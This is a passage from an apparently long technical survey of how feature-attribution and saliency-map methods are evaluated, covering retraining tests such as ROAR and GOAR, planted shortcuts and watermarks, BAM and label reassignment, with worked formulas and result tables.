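The other reason is class information leakage. In an example by Madsen and colleagues, the tester hides "and" only in positive reviews, so any "and" that remains identifies a negative review, like the stroke that stays only in the 7s. On the artificial stories, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60% of the words were hidden, so the score of −27.9% may partly reflect leakage. The score's 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about −77% to −10%.

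Recursion doesn't solve the problem of the swapped model either. By the fifth round, the map explains a fifth model, trained on what remained after four rounds of removal. Madsen and colleagues accept that they evaluate an architecture, not a specific trained model. Their result can help someone choose an attribution method for RoBERTa on a particular task, but an auditor with one finished model needs a different test. They later avoided the swap by fine-tuning the model that people will use so that it can handle missing words.

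### A fall in accuracy that retraining hides

Madsen and colleagues also tried their test on the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues had used to justify retraining. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Only the first four of the 16 features contain the signal z, while all 16 contain the disturbance η. Hooker and colleagues call the other twelve uninformative. When they removed those twelve features first, without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. They therefore took the fall as a sign that the test had gone wrong.

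The formula suggests another explanation, which Hooker and colleagues don't discuss. They fitted the linear model by least squares, so its weights are the inverse of the features' covariance matrix multiplied by their covariances with the label. Those covariances are proportional to a, because η and ε are unrelated to z. The covariance matrix is aaᵀ/100 + ddᵀ + I/100, where I is the identity matrix, and the first term only changes the overall scale of the weights. Inverting the rest gives

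w ∝ a − d(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01)

For each of the twelve "uninformative" features, aᵢ is zero but the weight is proportional to −dᵢ(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01). That weight is zero only if dᵢ or d·a is zero, which practically never happens with randomly drawn numbers. The model therefore uses the twelve features as suppressor variables, subtracting them to cancel η.

Hooker and colleagues drew a and d at random, but round numbers make the effect easier to follow. Let the four nonzero entries of a be 1. Let every entry of d be 1 except the fourth, which is −1. The weights are then about 0.875 for the first three features, 1.125 for the fourth and −0.125 for each of the other twelve. The disturbance almost vanishes from the output, because 3 × 0.875 − 1.125 − 12 × 0.125 = 0. The formula also gives the accuracies:

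| Features available | Original model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Only the four with signal | 57.7% | 83.3% |

When the twelve features are set to their average, zero, the original model's output contains 1.5η but only 0.375z, so the disturbance is much larger than the signal. Refitting changes the weights to about 0.5 for the first three features and 1.5 for the fourth, which cancels η without using the other features.

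The original model's drop of 27 percentage points shows that it relies on the removed features. The model is linear, so changing a feature changes the output by exactly the feature's weight times the change in its value, whereas an image network may respond arbitrarily to black squares. ROAR's small drop is also correct, but it shows that the four features contain almost as much information about the label as all 16 do.

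Setting a feature to zero while η remains in the others creates combinations that never occur in the data, but this doesn't make the twelve features irrelevant to the model. The same ambiguity arises with the heartbeat, where it matters whether the experimenter changes one channel or its cause.

A tester can still recognise a bad ranking without retraining the model. In this example, removing the first feature lowers the original model's accuracy to 59.9%, while removing one of the twelve lowers it only to 82.4%, so the tester could tell the correct ranking from the upside-down one.

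These weights also complicate Madsen and colleagues' check, which used a linear model's weights as its saliency map. That is about as faithful a map as one can imagine, yet ordinary ROAR scored it below the order that puts the four signal features first, while Recursive ROAR matched that order exactly. Madsen and colleagues attribute the lower score to redundancy among the four features. But a signal feature can also get a small weight because aᵢ is close to the term subtracted from it, and ordinary ROAR may then remove several cancelling features before it. In either case, both papers define the correct order by which features contain the signal, so agreement with that order shows that a test finds information about the label, but not necessarily what the model uses.

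### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) attribute ROAR's trouble with redundancy to deleting pixels one by one. Each remaining pixel keeps all its information, so if any one of several pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy doesn't fall until the last of them is gone, whatever order they are deleted in.

Park and colleagues demonstrated this with 64 features whose average is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a variance of 0.3. Any single feature identifies the class about 97% of the time. They took the gradient, which points in the right direction here, and mixed it with increasing amounts of random noise. ROAR and ROAD each gave the same result for every mixture.

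The result can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two examples from different classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting either coordinate leaves the other, which still separates them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the distance between the examples, but they then differ in only one coordinate, and deleting that one makes them identical.

GOAR subtracts the saliency map from the image, a little more each time, and trains a new network on the results. The network could learn to recognise the subtracted pattern, so before training, GOAR adds some noise to the image and uses a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise, to make it look normal again. When Park and colleagues left this step out, every attribution method did worse than a random one. They also count every image that has been misclassified at any stage, because subtracting too much can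 make the classes separable again.

GOAR ranked the noisy gradients correctly. In another experiment, Park and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, so they could compare maps with its known coefficients. Across three datasets and six measures of agreement, GOAR's scores correlated positively with agreement in all 18 cases, from 0.15 to 1.00, while ROAR's correlations were all negative.

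The example with 64 features is less damaging to ROAR than it looks, because ROAR tests only the order of the features, and no order is wrong when all are equally important. Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the goal is to rank them. GOAR subtracts scores from pixel values as if both were amounts of brightness, but many maps don't provide scores of that kind. This method suits the gradient, which is a direction in the space of images, better than SHAP, whose scores are shares of the model's output. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best under GOAR on every kind of dataset, which may partly reflect this fit. GOAR also trains new networks, so it doesn't solve the problem of the swapped model.

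### Better scores from less informative maps

Song and colleagues (first posted in 2023, revised in June 2026) use the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to question retraining scores. Under this inequality, processing a message can't add information about its source. For example, someone with only a photocopy of a letter can sharpen the copy but can't recover a line the copier missed.

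Here the source is the trained network together with the attribution method, and the message is the saliency map. Suppose a program alters the map without access to the image, the label or the network. For any given image, the altered map can't contain more information about the network than the original. If a higher ROAR ranking meant a map contained more information about the network, such a program should never improve the ranking.

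Song and colleagues prove that it can, using an example with two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin, and the label equals x₁. A third coin decides whether the map ranks x₁ or x₂ first. This coin stands for whatever the network or the attribution method treats as important. The tester sets the top-ranked feature to 0 and trains a new network, which isn't told which feature was removed. It can receive three different inputs:

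| Altered input (x₁, x₂) | How often it occurs | Chance that the label is 1 | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| (0, 1) | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. The label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Given the altered input, an average of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.66 bits remain, so the input contains about 0.34 bits of information about the label.

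Now a program adds the map's two scores, gives the total to x₁ and gives slightly less to x₂. The scores were always 1 and 2 in some order, so the new map always gives 3 to x₁ and a little under 3 to x₂. It no longer contains any information about the network. But the tester removes x₁ every time, which leaves 0 bits of information about the label and an accuracy of 50%. Lower accuracy is better in ROAR, so the uninformative map ranks above the original.

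The program succeeds only because the label happens to equal x₁. If the label equalled x₂, the new map would get the worst possible score. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The failure also has the same cause as in the case with interchangeable features. When the network relies on x₂, a correct map ranks x₂ first, and ROAR penalises it because x₁ is what predicts the label.

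### Blurred maps and random blocks

To check whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues took real saliency maps and either blurred them slightly or applied max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. They used three image datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). With nine kinds of map, including controls, and three removal fractions (10%, 30% and 50%), this gave 81 comparisons for each test. The table shows how often the processing improved the score.

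| Test | Blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The direction of the improvements was very consistent, though some were small and the comparisons aren't independent because they share networks and images. The main exception was Grad-CAM, which had mixed results, probably because its maps are already coarse.

Song and colleagues had expected this from an experiment without saliency maps. They deleted either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs, then retrained.

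| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither control uses any information about the network, but the rectangle does far more damage. At 90% removal, it leaves only a strip or a border of the picture.

A random rectangle would therefore easily meet the usual standard of success, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a substantially larger drop in accuracy than random masking causes. On Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs, the best method Hooker and colleagues tested lowered accuracy to 5.20% at 90% removal, about the same as the rectangle did on CUB-200. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the datasets and training differ. But without a control that removes equally compact regions, they make it hard to attribute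 VarGrad's success to the information it uses from the network.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) had already offered an explanation for this. Its own grainy maps left parts of each feature visible, and the retrained network could still use those parts, whereas Grad-CAM's smooth maps covered the features completely.

Song and colleagues then measured how compact each removal mask was by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask. For example, four removed pixels in a 2 × 2 block share 8 edges with the rest of the image, while four isolated pixels share 16. Across the unprocessed maps, lower total variation went with lower accuracy after retraining. A linear fit accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed.

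That is a strong association, but it doesn't prove that compactness caused all of the differences. The comparison included only a handful of attribution methods, and the smoother ones may also have been more faithful. The processing experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed only the map.

### Whether blurring improves the map

A saliency map can lose information about the network and still become more accurate as a ranking, so the data processing inequality doesn't show that a blurred map is worse. Reversing a ranking shows how information and accuracy differ. It loses no information, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it, but a reader who takes the reversed map at face value will be completely misled.

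Blurring may do this to a noisy map. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels matter equally, but each score contains independent random noise. The average of the nine scores has a third as much noise, so it is a better guide to whether the region matters. The original map contained all of this information, but a tester who ranks single pixels doesn't use it.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) supports this with a test that doesn't involve retraining. The researchers put photographs of different classes into a grid and checked whether the map for one class highlighted the photograph of that class. Blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients made them significantly better at this, particularly for networks without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values. The blur also spread some scores into neighbouring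 photographs, which lowered the results on a related test.

Some of the gain under ROAR could therefore come from locating the important region better. But the random rectangle is placed without any information about where that region is, so compactness must also help by itself. Blurring the map of a different image, or of an untrained network, would help separate the two effects. If blurring raised the scores of those maps as much as those of the correct ones, the improvement would come from the shape of the mask.

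Song and colleagues recommend against ranking attribution methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't advise researchers to abandon either test. They ask researchers to report the total variation of the maps next to the accuracy. They warn that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the map. Their evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels contain similar information, and they leave open how far the bias extends to text or graphs.

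## Planting objects, backgrounds and shortcuts in training data

Retraining tests replace the network, which makes it hard to tell what the original one relied on. An experimenter can avoid this by altering the training data first and then explaining the network that results. The usual design has four steps:

1. Add a feature to the training images of one class, such as a red square on every picture of a sheep.
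2. Train a network on these images.
3. Add the feature to test images, or take it away, and measure how the network's answers change.
4. Compute saliency maps for the same network and check whether they highlight the feature.

Step 3 is a counterfactual check. It compares the network's outputs for two versions of an image that differ only in the planted feature. Without this check, the experimenter knows that the feature predicts the label but not whether the network learned to use it. The training data contain images with and without the feature, so both versions resemble the training data more than a photograph full of grey squares does.

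### A white corner that means "automobile"

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, gives a small worked example. Birchfield trained two networks to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 300 training images of each class. The first network was trained on the ordinary images. For the second, a white 5 × 5 pixel square covered the top-left corner of every automobile in the training set.

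| Network | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The marked test set must have the marker on automobiles only, because the second network would misclassify marked cats and could not then reach 98.0% accuracy. The cats are the same in both test sets, so the whole gain of 35 percentage points comes from the automobiles. If the two classes are equally common, the marker raised the share of automobiles that the network recognised by 70 percentage points, from at most 30% to at least 96%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the corner.

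Birchfield then counted how often a saliency map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the 5 × 5 corner, which makes up 2.4% of the image.

| Network and test images | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker, clean images | 56% | 92% |

On marked images, both methods highlighted the marker when the network used it and never when it didn't. On clean images, however, Grad-CAM usually highlighted an empty corner.

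### Highlighting a marker that isn't there

Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour because Grad-CAM exposes the shortcut even in images without the marker. There is a good case for this, since the second network treats a white corner as evidence for "automobile" and therefore a corner without white as evidence for "cat". Zhou and colleagues make the same point with images that have a watermark at the top if positive and at the bottom if negative. A network can classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty, so a test that counts only the bottom watermark as correct would fail a correct map. They therefore count every region that any planted change could alter.

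Whether a method should highlight the empty corner depends on what it measures. A high gradient there is correct if brightening the corner would push the network towards "automobile". Occlusion gives the corner a score close to zero if the network treats a grey corner like any other unmarked one. Both maps would correctly show what their methods measure, although someone who saw the empty corner highlighted would probably conclude that the method was broken.

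Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report the opposite result. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom-right corner of the sheep training images. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal. Bacha and George say this is expected because the square isn't in the image.

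A single image is weak evidence against Birchfield's whole test set, but both results are possible. Grad-CAM can highlight a location only if at least one of the network's feature maps is active there. When there is no red square, the corner stays dark if the network has learned to detect red squares, but lights up if it has learned to detect an ordinary, unmarked corner. Birchfield's network applies the same filters everywhere and then pools the results, so it can probably recognise the corner only by the blank padding around the image. For the network trained without the marker, Birchfield reports how often the map peaks in the corner of marked images, but not of clean ones, which would help here.

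Bacha and George's solution is to compute a map of a training image instead of the test image. They look for training images that would change the network's weights in a similar direction to the test image, then compute which pixels of the training image this similarity depends on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. This method can reveal a feature missing from the test image. However, it shows where the network learned the shortcut and doesn't show which test pixels the network used.

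### Objects pasted into scenes

It is hard to say how much of a map's total score a planted feature should get. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoid this question by checking only whether the feature gets a higher score when it matters more. They call their framework BAM.

Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, and each image has two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images.

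| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two figures near 10% are less informative about what each network relies on, because no network could have done better. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a dog on a grey background gives no information about the scene it came from. The 93.1% and 95.5% are more informative, because they show that each network does slightly better without the part of the image that is irrelevant to its task. A dog should therefore get a higher score in a map of the object network than in a map of the scene network, whatever the exact scores.

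BAM has three scores, all based on the average attribution inside the region that the object occupies:

- The model contrast score is the average for the object network minus the average for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the percentage of images in which the scene network's map gives the object a lower score than the part of the scene behind it.
- The input independence rate is the percentage of images in which the region's score changes by less than 10% when Yang and Kim add a dog that leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

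Because the model contrast score compares two networks, a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would get a contrast score of zero. The same method would get a perfect result on a test that only required low scores for irrelevant dogs.

Grad-CAM had the best contrast of the saliency methods. Guided Backprop showed the dog's outline almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates. On the last measure, most methods scored the neutral dog much higher than the scene in over 80% of images, but these two did not. But the gradient had low contrast between the two networks, so its rank depends on which comparison matters to the user.

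The neutral dog is the least convincing part of BAM. Yang and Kim adjust the pixels of a dog until the network's output is nearly the same as without the dog. But the network may still use the dog even if the output doesn't change. The dog alters the scene pixels beneath it, and the adjustment may have added evidence that makes up for the evidence lost from the scene. A map that highlights the dog could then be correct.

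Yang and Kim also varied how informative a dog was about the scene. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest images had dogs in all ten training sets. The table shows the accuracy on bamboo forests.

| Scene classes with dogs | With the dog | Without the dog | Drop in points |
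|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The drop in the dog's importance looks more like a single step between six and seven classes than the general decline Yang and Kim describe. In the first row, only bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog identifies the class perfectly. The network still recognises 78% of the forests without a dog, so it had learned to use the bamboo as well.

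### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in their training data on a photograph of the sky and every dog on a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On new pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, the network labelled sky as bird and bamboo as dog 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

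They tested 15 attribution methods against an ideal map that credits only the background, not the animal. They scored each method's map with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075.

Adebayo and colleagues also used a more lenient reference, which weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without the animal. With this reference, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad went from second-last to first. They conclude that the methods do identify the planted background. The scores are weak evidence for that, though, because the reference comes partly from the method being tested. An edge filter that doesn't use the network would trace the same bamboo stalks with and without the dog, so it would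 probably also score well.

Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They found that a model trained on this dataset can achieve high accuracy from the animal alone, from the background alone, or from both together. The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animal. If the network uses both, the "ideal" map is wrong, and a method that correctly gives the dog some credit may score lower for it. The ideal map also leaves a dog-shaped hole, whose outline reveals the class.

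An experimenter could partly settle this with a counterfactual check, putting dogs on sky backgrounds. If the network called them birds, the background would evidently outweigh the animal, though the animal might still have some influence. If the network still called them dogs, it would have learned to rely little on the background, despite the perfect correlation between background and animal in the training data.

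The objection mostly doesn't apply to BAM's comparison of the object and scene networks, because objects and scenes are unrelated in its data, so a network can't improve its guess about the scene by looking at the dog. Zhou and colleagues also worry about distribution shift in the altered test images. That seems a minor problem for the two BAM networks, since the evidence for them is that accuracy did not fall when the irrelevant part was missing.

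The objection applies more directly to the BAM networks with dogs in only some scenes, where both the dog and the bamboo predict the label. The accuracy drops measure the dog's actual influence. They support the claim that a dog matters more to a network that loses 20 points of accuracy without it than to one that loses none, which is all BAM requires. Zhou and colleagues make a planted feature indispensable by randomly reassigning the labels so that the original features are no longer enough to predict them.

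Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
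| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said that the maps for the network that relied on the background didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

### A hospital tag that the user doesn't know about

In most planting experiments, the person who judges the map knows where the feature is, unlike an engineer looking for an unknown artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied both situations with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in a single class.

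They didn't assume that the network had learned the signal. For each network they computed a spurious score:

score = P(the network predicts class j once the signal is added, given that it didn't before)

Here j is the class that had the signal during training. If adding the tag to 100 images of other classes makes the network assign 90 of them to class j, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

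This is a much better answer to Zhou and colleagues' objection than accuracy on backgrounds alone, because the tag has to override whatever else is in the image. It still doesn't prove that the network uses *only* the tag, but Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps with a reference that assigns all importance to the tag, so a map that also highlights bone may score too low.

The next table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled this reference. A useful method should score high for the spurious network and low for the normal one, which doesn't use the tag.

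| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The first column looks less encouraging when compared with the second. For dog breeds, the two kinds of network were nearly indistinguishable, and the gradient map looked more like the tag when the network didn't use the tag. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it.

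In Birchfield's example, by contrast, the marker never had the highest score in the maps of the network trained without it. The two results are compatible, because a tag can score fairly high without scoring highest. Structural similarity may also exaggerate the problem, because a small tag leaves most of the reference map empty, so any map that is dark almost everywhere will resemble it to some extent.

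Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who has no tagged images. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that an engineer would not discover an unknown signal from the maps. By their rule of thumb, however, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. Their conclusion still seems right in practice, because the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

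It was even harder to show that a network relied on the blurred background. All the methods did poorly at this, even when the test images had the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then repeated the study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median recommendation for a network that relied on such a signal; lower is better.

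| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It was the only method that led people to reject the network, and only when they knew about the signals beforehand. SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful than no explanation did, but they were undecided, with a median of 3.

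All of these experiments use images. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2021) developed a similar protocol that plants shortcuts to test attribution methods for text classifiers. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of that work, how well a method performs depends on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset. A method that finds one kind of planted word may therefore miss another.

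### Shortcuts that appear only sometimes

Real artefacts rarely appear in every image of a class. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and varied the share of zebra images with a watermark in a random corner. They computed saliency maps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They then divided each test image into named segments such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", ranked the segments by average attribution, and averaged the ranks over all images.

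The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebras had one, but accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% did. Beyond that point, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the extreme, the network classified every image without a watermark as a horse. The watermark's average rank changed much less over the same range, from about 2.3 to 1.5.

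Hinns and Martens infer that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut before it affects accuracy. This is plausible because a watermark can affect a network's confidence long before it changes any answer. But the higher rank could be partly a false alarm like those in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Measuring how much the watermark changes the network's score for "zebra" would help separate these two explanations. Hinns and Martens also themselves added "watermark" to the list of segments, so their test doesn't show that the method would find an artefact nobody had thought of.

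Bacha and George ran a similar experiment with dogs, ships and automobiles, adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in 17 steps. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network soon began to mistake ships with the patch for dogs, but it continued to recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. Testing dogs without the patch is the less sensitive check because they still look like dogs. An experimenter who only removes a planted feature from its own class can therefore underestimate how much the network relies on it, so it is worth adding the feature to other classes too, as the spurious score does.

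### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared three kinds of shortcut on the task of recognising items of clothing pasted onto small photographs. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

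They measured reliance by testing the network on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. A ResNet-18 did better with the patch alone than with the clothing alone at all three correlation strengths, including the lowest, where the patch was wrong half the time. With backgrounds and tints, the network relied mostly on the clothing when the correlation was weak and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation grew stronger. Reliance therefore depends on how easily the network can learn the planted feature as well as on the correlation, so an experimenter has to measure it separately for each kind of feature.

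A tint also covers the whole image, so there is no particular region for a saliency map to highlight. The same difficulty arises with natural shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that may use a person's sex as a shortcut when they diagnose disease from chest X-rays or brain scans. Networks can recognise sex in such images, but people often can't see how.

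Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks, somewhat as BAM compares two. One is the network under examination, another learned the same task from data balanced by sex, and the third predicts sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical attribution. If the examined network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's is, the examined network may be using sex as a shortcut. Achara and colleagues report that the correlations between rankings reflect how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data, and can distinguish localised from diffuse shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, since two networks can use different information from the same region, and researchers cannot remove signs of a patient's sex from an X-ray as easily as they can remove a white square.

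Dembinsky and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether training can steer a network away from shortcuts. Some of their methods penalised the network if its gradient map highlighted anything other than the clothing. This raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional images that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the maps less.

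In one case with a strong patch shortcut, a combination of these methods made the network rely less on the patch and made the maps highlight the clothing more. Yet the maps did worse in a removal test than before. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the network had, so they understated how much it still used the patch. If so, a saliency method that reveals a planted patch in an ordinary network may miss it in a network trained to produce good-looking maps.

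## Reassigning labels so that a model must use the planted feature

A network trained on images of dogs in bamboo forests can recognize them by either the dog or the background. Zhou and colleagues change labels at random before planting a feature, so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using that feature.

### Two changes to the dataset

Imagine a collection of X-rays, each with the label "cancer" or "healthy". In the first step, label reassignment, the experimenter keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. Nothing in an image reveals whether its label was flipped. If r is 0.8, even a model that reads the tissue perfectly will be wrong about a fifth of the images. If r is 0.2, the model can do just as well by always giving the opposite answer. The highest accuracy that any model can expect from the original features is therefore

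p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, this is 50%, the same as guessing. With more than two classes, the experimenter chooses a probability for changing each old label to each new one, and p* is the largest of these.

In the second step, the experimenter alters the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labeled "cancer". The table shows the result for r = 0.5.

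| Tissue | Coin toss | New label | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Keep | Cancer | Yes |
| Tumour | Flip | Healthy | No |
| No tumour | Keep | Healthy | No |
| No tumour | Flip | Cancer | Yes |

Half of the tumours are now labelled "healthy", so the tissue is useless for predicting the label. The watermark, however, always matches the label. A model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the watermark.

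A model could also get lucky on a small test set. Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images for each network and usually looked only at networks with an accuracy above 95%, which is 190 correct answers. For a model that ignores the watermark, getting 190 right at r = 0.5 is like tossing at least 190 heads in 200 throws:

P = Σₙ C(200, n)/2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, with n running from 190 to 200

We can therefore rule out luck, even across hundreds of networks. The margin shrinks as r approaches 1. At r = 0.9, a model that used the original features perfectly and ignored the watermark would reach 190 correct answers about 0.8% of the time. At r = 1, the original labels are intact, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the watermark.

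### The joint effective region

The effective region of an alteration is the set of pixels that it changes. A correct map may highlight pixels outside the effective region of the image's own alteration, as with the watermarks at the top of positive images and at the bottom of negative ones. Three different networks could classify such images perfectly:

| Rule the network has learned | Pixels it uses |
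|---|---|
| Positive if there is a watermark at the top, otherwise negative | Top edge |
| Negative if there is a watermark at the bottom, otherwise positive | Bottom edge |
| Compare the two edges | Both edges |

Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which is the union of the effective regions of all alterations in the dataset. Here it consists of both edges, and the correct maps for all three networks lie inside it. If a watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, the whole rectangle belongs to the region.

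To score a map, Zhou and colleagues compute the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F, divided by Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Suppose the region covers 10 of 100 pixels, with an average score of 3 inside and 1 outside. Attr% is then 30/(30 + 90) = 25%. A map with random scores would get 10% on average, which is the region's share of the image. The random baseline of 50% given in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* is right only for a region that covers half of the image.

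Attr% is a strict measure when the region is small. If the region covers 5% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, Attr% is only 34%, even though anyone looking at the map would notice the artefact. Such a map would probably pass Birchfield's test, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marker.

### Bird photographs with five artefacts

Zhou and colleagues wanted a task that is hard without the artefact and easy with it. They trained a ResNet-34 on bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most. On new photographs from Flickr, a network of this kind mistook 33 of 100 Forster's terns for common terns. The Flickr collection had 1,200 photographs per species, split into 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They then trained networks from random weights and used five alterations that could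 plausibly enter a dataset by accident.

| Alteration | Joint effective region | Possible cause in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Camera movement or artistic editing |
| Dimming | A central circle | Time of day or artificial light |
| Colour shift | A vertical stripe | Errors in converting colours |
| Random pixels | A vertical stripe | Data lost in transmission |
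| Watermark ("IMG" and four digits) | The rectangle in which it can appear | Naming the photographer |

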